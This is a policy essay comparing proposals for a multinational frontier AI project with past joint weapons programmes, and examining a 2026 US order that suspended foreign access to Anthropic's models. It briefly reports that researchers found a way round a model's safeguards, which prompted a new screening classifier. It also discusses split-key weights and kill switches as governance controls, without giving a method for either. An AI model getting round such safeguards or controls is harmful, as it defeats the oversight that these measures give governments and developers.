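Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, want "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with some AI capability, to build a leading model without the United States or China. They fear that a country relying on foreign models could be cut off, and that it would import the values its suppliers built in. Their economic argument resembles the one for joint fighters: partners save by sharing the cost of training a model, which, unlike the cost of running it, does not grow with the number of users in each country. They project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028. They promise members collective governance and guaranteed access, and cite CERN and Airbus as precedents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead includes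 a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

The research organisation Forethought prefers a different precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was the body that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own a global satellite network. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but 14 kinds of important decision also needed at least 12.5 per cent from other members. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated the best terms they could. In return for signing quickly, they got a promise to renegotiate the terms later. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent.

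Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this precedent into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought describes the note as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong, but the note answers questions that MAGIC leaves open.

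| | MAGIC, 2023 | Forethought's plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of behaviour | Safe, limited designs, with nothing on whose values they follow | Two thirds of the votes set limits on the model's specification, such as no loyalty to a single country |
| Voting | No rules | In proportion to investment, with 52% for the United States |
| Weights | One highly secure site, or a few linked laboratories | Encrypted, with a part held by each founder, if this is technically feasible |
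| Withdrawal | No rules | No rules, but a state that trains large models without permission loses all AI-related trade |

The two-thirds voting rule protects the other members less than it seems to. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity, the other founders together 15 and countries in good standing 10. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all of it, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 points that carry votes, or 67.5 per cent. It could then decide on the model's specification by itself, unless the treaty counted the two thirds against all equity. The rule in Forethought's summary would prevent this by also requiring two thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty leaves that condition out. Under either version, the other members could not change the specification against American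 wishes.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Countries that use American models today have no vote, and a US government order in June 2026 showed how they could lose access. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, to find flaws in important software before attackers did. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to deny both versions to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

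According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Model weights are the clearest example of a technology that such controls could cover, but this model's weights had never left Anthropic's servers. Foreign users only sent requests and received answers, and it is far from clear that American law treats this as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote use. Anthropic complied within hours, so the legal doubt did not help foreign users.

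Most foreign users, like Americans, lost Fable 5 for 19 days. Foreign cyber defenders were worse off. On 26 June the US government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners' access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In early June the EU's cybersecurity agency had agreed terms for using Mythos 5, but Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the EU lost this access within days. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that 200 institutions in 15 countries had received an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The US order did not name that model, so these institutions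 presumably kept it.

Fable 5 also behaved differently when it came back. The government had acted after researchers at Amazon found a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a program that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Foreign governments had no part in approving this change. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying his officials had approved Fable 5 "to ensure alignment across the US Government". Fortune (2026) paraphrased this as alignment with US interests, which goes further than his words.

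Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said this was something that could happen "with overreliance on certain models", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* predicts that Europe will gradually move its national security data to home-grown systems while businesses keep using American ones. Uncertainty remained after the order ended. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said that the US government had still not published its framework for approving new models, and that nobody outside could tell whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

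The episode is good evidence about dependence. The loss of access took effect much faster than a shortage of F-35 parts would, because a remote user can't run the model once the server stops responding. The episode is weaker evidence about a joint project, since none of the affected governments had paid for the model or signed a treaty about it.

### Five premises and what would count against them

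The argument from joint weapons to a joint AI has five premises. If all five are true, member states will argue about the model's behaviour even after agreeing on a specification. States with a good alternative will get their way or leave, and the rest will stay with less control than they were promised.

| Premise | An observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Members will differ over behaviour as they did over requirements | Several governments agree on what the model may do in war and whose instructions come first, and keep to this through two or three new models |
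| 2. A member with a strong developer will bargain hardest and leave earliest | That member accepts another's leadership, or members without a developer leave first |
| 3. Penalties delay exit and turn it into renegotiation | A member accepts the penalty and leaves at once, without asking for new terms |
| 4. The member holding the weights will keep them, whatever it has promised | It gives another government a complete copy of the current model that works without its consent |
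| 5. Some disputes over values will really be about leadership and access | Governments that get the wording they asked for stop caring who leads |

### Premise 1: members will differ over behaviour

Close allies already disagree about AI in public. In February 2025, the EU and more than 60 countries endorsed a statement at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused because of its references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Forethought's proposed founders include both countries and two EU members. But refusing to endorse a declaration has few consequences, and governments might compromise more readily over a model they had paid for.

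The better reason to doubt this premise is that a model's behaviour is easier to vary between partners than an aircraft's weight. The partners in 1985 had to choose one airframe, while a model can answer differently in different countries. A government that wants other answers about its history or its tax law can retrain its own version cheaply, and its partners need not care.

But the other members would care about a change to the AI's behaviour if it also affected them.

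| Behaviour | Could each member have its own version? |
|---|---|
| Language, tone, knowledge of local law | Yes |
| Answers on sensitive political subjects | Technically yes, though others may object to paying for a model that censors |
| Help with finding and exploiting software flaws | Not safely, because the victims may be in another member country |
| Whose orders the model follows when two members conflict | No |
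| Whether the model accepts correction and shutdown | No, if a failure in one country could spread |

The June order concerned the third row. So for most everyday purposes, a model's behaviour is easier to divide among members than an aircraft's weight, though it is harder to divide for the most dangerous ones. A joint project could leave the first two rows to its members, but it would do well to settle the last three before training. The premise therefore seems right for a short list of subjects, but wrong if it means that members will quarrel over everything the model says.

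### Premise 2: the member with a strong developer

France could leave the European fighter programme because Dassault was already building another fighter. The United States would have the same advantage in a joint AI project because it has several of the world's best AI developers. It would also be the most expensive member to lose. If it paid 52 per cent of the cost and then left, every other member's bill would slightly more than double.

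Intelsat does not fit this premise well. The United States could have built the satellites alone, and Forethought found no substantial foreign pressure on it to share them. The United States still invited its allies and later accepted a large cut in its voting share. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which a purely American network would not have provided, and it needed other countries' consent for ground stations. A strong member may therefore stay in a project that gives it something it cannot get alone.

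The United States also led Intelsat from the start, and Americans managed the satellites well into the 1970s. Dassault fought hardest when it thought it might lose control of the design, a risk the United States did not face in Intelsat's early years. The premise is more plausible in a narrower form: a member with a strong developer will leave if it cannot lead.

In a European project, the nearest equivalent to Dassault would be the French AI company Mistral. But building alone would be a worse option for France than it was in 1985. France could spread the cost of the Rafale over decades, while a leading AI developer may have to spend something like the projected $6.6 billion on a training run and then soon pay for a better one. France might bargain as hard as it did over the fighter and still find leaving too expensive.

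The premise that a partner with a strong domestic industry leaves earliest is weakest on timing. France dropped out of MEADS before the first agreement because it was short of money, and Germany tried to leave the Eurofighter programme although it had no national fighter to turn to. A shortage of money or a change of government can also lead a partner to leave, and the weapons cases do not show that such exits come later than those driven by a strong domestic industry.

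### Premise 3: penalties and renegotiation

Penalties helped keep Germany in the Eurofighter programme because they were large compared with what it could save by leaving. In a joint AI programme, they may be small compared with what a state expects to gain by leaving. If a government believes its own model will soon give it a decisive economic or military advantage, a penalty of a few billion dollars will hardly influence it.

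Both treaty plans would instead punish a defector through trade. Hausenloy and colleagues' plan would cut off its supply of chips, and Forethought's would exclude it from all AI-related trade. This would be a severe threat to a country like Canada or the Netherlands, which could not build a leading model without imported chips. Its force against the United States would depend on the allies acting together. The German Marshall Fund points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control important parts of the chip supply chain, so they have something to withhold. But data centres already running would keep working, and the allies would lose American models at the same time. The threat is stronger in a long dispute than in a short one, as with an embargo on aircraft parts.

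Notice periods also have different effects when models improve so quickly. The Eurofighter's airframe contract required nine months' consultation and notice, a small part of a programme that lasted decades. At the rate Mozilla describes, the length of task that leading models can complete roughly triples in nine months. If a departing member could use the joint model throughout its notice period, it could learn from a much better model than the one it had decided to leave. Losing access on the first day would make the notice period itself a punishment. A treaty should specify whether a departing member keeps access during the notice period, and neither plan does.

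Intelsat's weaker members accepted poor terms because they knew the terms would be renegotiated by a set date. Forethought's plan copies this by requiring new arrangements within five years after AGI is developed, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. This deadline seems too late. If AGI is as powerful as the plan assumes, the member that controls it may no longer need to offer anybody better terms by then. Renegotiating after each new generation of models would give the weaker members more protection, but it would mean constant negotiation.

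This premise probably holds only for members that depend on the project. The American exit from MEADS roughly followed this pattern. Because of the penalties, the United States kept paying for two more years, but the Pentagon still did not buy the weapon.

### Premise 4: who keeps the weights

In 2006 the United States promised Britain operational sovereignty over the F-35, and in 2009 it refused to hand over the source code. A government hosting a joint model would have stronger reasons to refuse, because stolen weights are much easier to use than stolen source code. Each additional copy makes theft or an accidental leak more likely, so a host could withhold the weights in good faith.

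Engineers might be able to prevent any single state from holding the AI's complete weights. Under Forethought's plan, each of the nine founders would keep a part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Half of the computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding states would have kill switches for the data centres. Forethought says openly that these measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the computers once AGI exists.

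This is a serious answer, and no weapons programme had anything like it, but both the split key and the kill switch have weaknesses. Splitting the key protects only the stored copies. Computers ordinarily need the decrypted weights to run a model, so a project that serves millions of users has working copies in its data centres all day, and their safety depends on the security of the chips and the honesty of the people around them. A kill switch can stop those computers, but it cannot erase a copy that the host has already moved elsewhere. And if each founder could use the switch alone, any of the nine could stop the model for all the others in an unrelated dispute.

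Intelsat shared its technology, giving members free access to inventions and technical data. But the armed forces had separate satellite systems, so the shared technology was less sensitive than a leading AI model would be. The premise is the best supported of the five because it assumes only that the host values security and has physical control. A member that cannot accept this should ask for computers on its own territory before it pays, since a promise of later access is worth much less.

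### Premise 5: values, leadership and access

In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues give several reasons for a joint model, including democratic values, sovereignty, economic growth and national security. A government concerned only about values could cheaply retrain an open model. Abecassis and colleagues reject reliance on open models partly because developers can restrict their licences, governments may block the release of the most capable ones, and countries that lag behind will lose money. These are good reasons, but they concern access and income rather than values. If the members of such a project later fell out over "European values" in the specification, it would be sensible to check whether they were also competing to host the data centre.

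Moral objections to a shared AI's specification can be sincere, because governments care more about what an AI tells their citizens than about the wing area of a fighter. A minister who treats every such objection as a disguised claim for jobs will miss the sincere ones. As with FCAS, it helps to ask whether a government would accept its preferred specification under another country's leadership.

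The June order shows that such judgements are difficult even when much of the evidence is public. Rozenshtein reports that the government said Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw a model that could help make cyber weapons. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that other companies' models could do the same things. The Pentagon was in a legal fight with the company at the time, and the defence secretary celebrated the order.

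The government lifted its controls after Anthropic added the new classifier, which is consistent with a real security concern. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the order, so Anthropic was not the only target. But Anthropic says government researchers found even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, security alone does not easily explain a ban on every foreign user. Both motives may have been present, as they were in most of the weapons disputes.

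### Famous cases and forgotten ones

Historians and journalists write more often about joint programmes that fall apart, so arguments based on well-known cases probably exaggerate how often partners leave. A fair estimate would need a list of all joint programmes that shows which partners left, and nobody seems to have published one.

Little is known about how often joint weapons programmes lose a partner or collapse, so both figures here are rough. Heuninckx cites 59 European programmes between 1945 and the end of the century. At least eight collaborations from that period lost a member or collapsed: the Franco-British swing-wing aircraft, the Tornado, the European fighter, the NH90, the Horizon frigate, the NATO frigate, the guided anti-tank rocket and the air-defence missile that Britain left in 1993. If all eight are among the 59, the rate is at least 14 per cent, because nobody has checked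 the others. RAND found that eight of 11 joint fighter programmes, or 73 per cent, lost a partner or ended very early. A leading AI model is more like a fighter than a truck or a radio, because fighters are also unusually expensive and important to national industries. This is a reason to expect a rate nearer the upper figure for a jointly built AI, but a weak one, given so few cases.

The plans for a joint AI have the opposite bias. They cite CERN, Airbus and Intelsat, successful projects chosen to make a joint AI seem possible. Intelsat is the best precedent of the three because its technology mattered strategically, whereas CERN publishes its basic research and Airbus sells airliners that no member needs to alter in secret. But Intelsat lost much of its importance once members could build their own regional systems.

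Selection matters most for the second and third premises, which are about how often and how early members leave. It matters less for the fourth, which is about whether a state that holds the code will share it, because that can only be tested in cases where a partner asked for the code. In two such cases, the F-35 and the FS-X, the United States refused. GCAP may turn out differently, since its partners have promised to share from the beginning.

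### Months instead of decades

The Eurofighter partners took years to agree on what to build. A joint AI project that negotiated that slowly would still be discussing its first specification when other developers were several generations ahead. In June 2026 the ban, negotiation, changes to safeguards and return took less than three weeks in total, but only one government and one company had to agree.

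Fast development makes some disputes less serious. An air force has to live with a bad compromise over an airframe for 40 years, while AI developers can correct a specification in the next model, or sooner. Governments that know this may concede more easily. But each new model gives members a chance to reopen the agreement, and weapons partners most often left or stalled at the start of a new phase. A project that released two models a year would reach as many such points in three years as a fighter programme does in several decades. Fast development probably leads to more disputes with less at stake in each, until members believe that one model will give its owner a lasting lead. They would then have strong reason to fight over that model, since they could not count on correcting a bad compromise in the next one.

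### A partner's AI as a danger to the others

When France left to build the Rafale, its former partners lost some export orders, but the aircraft did not endanger them. A member that leaves a joint AI project with a copy of a powerful model could remove the safeguards and use it to attack its former partners' networks, or could fail to protect it from theft. It might also alter the model carelessly and not notice that the new version behaves badly. The weapons cases offer almost no guidance on these risks, because the partners in a fighter programme could let a difficult member go and merely pay more.

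Members of a joint AI project may not feel able to let a partner leave and develop the system separately. Forethought's draft treaty requires models that nobody can realistically modify to make unsafe, which rules out a free right to fork them. It also forbids members to train models using more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. The note lists cyberattacks and even strikes on data centres among the threats that other countries could make against an American solo project. Its author considers such threats far outside current politics but more likely if governments believed that AGI was near. In that case, agreements on the spread of nuclear weapons would be a better guide than the history of the Eurofighter, because their members care about what a state does after it leaves.

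How much this changes the predictions depends on which models are publicly available. While companies publish open models only months behind the best, a departing member's copy adds little to what any state or criminal group can already download. The remaining members could then treat an exit much as the Eurofighter partners treated France's. If governments stop the release of the most capable models, as Abecassis and colleagues expect them to try, the joint project's weights will be far more dangerous in the wrong hands. Its members would then have reason to refuse copies from the start and to make leaving very difficult, and a government should assume when it joins that it may have to leave with nothing.
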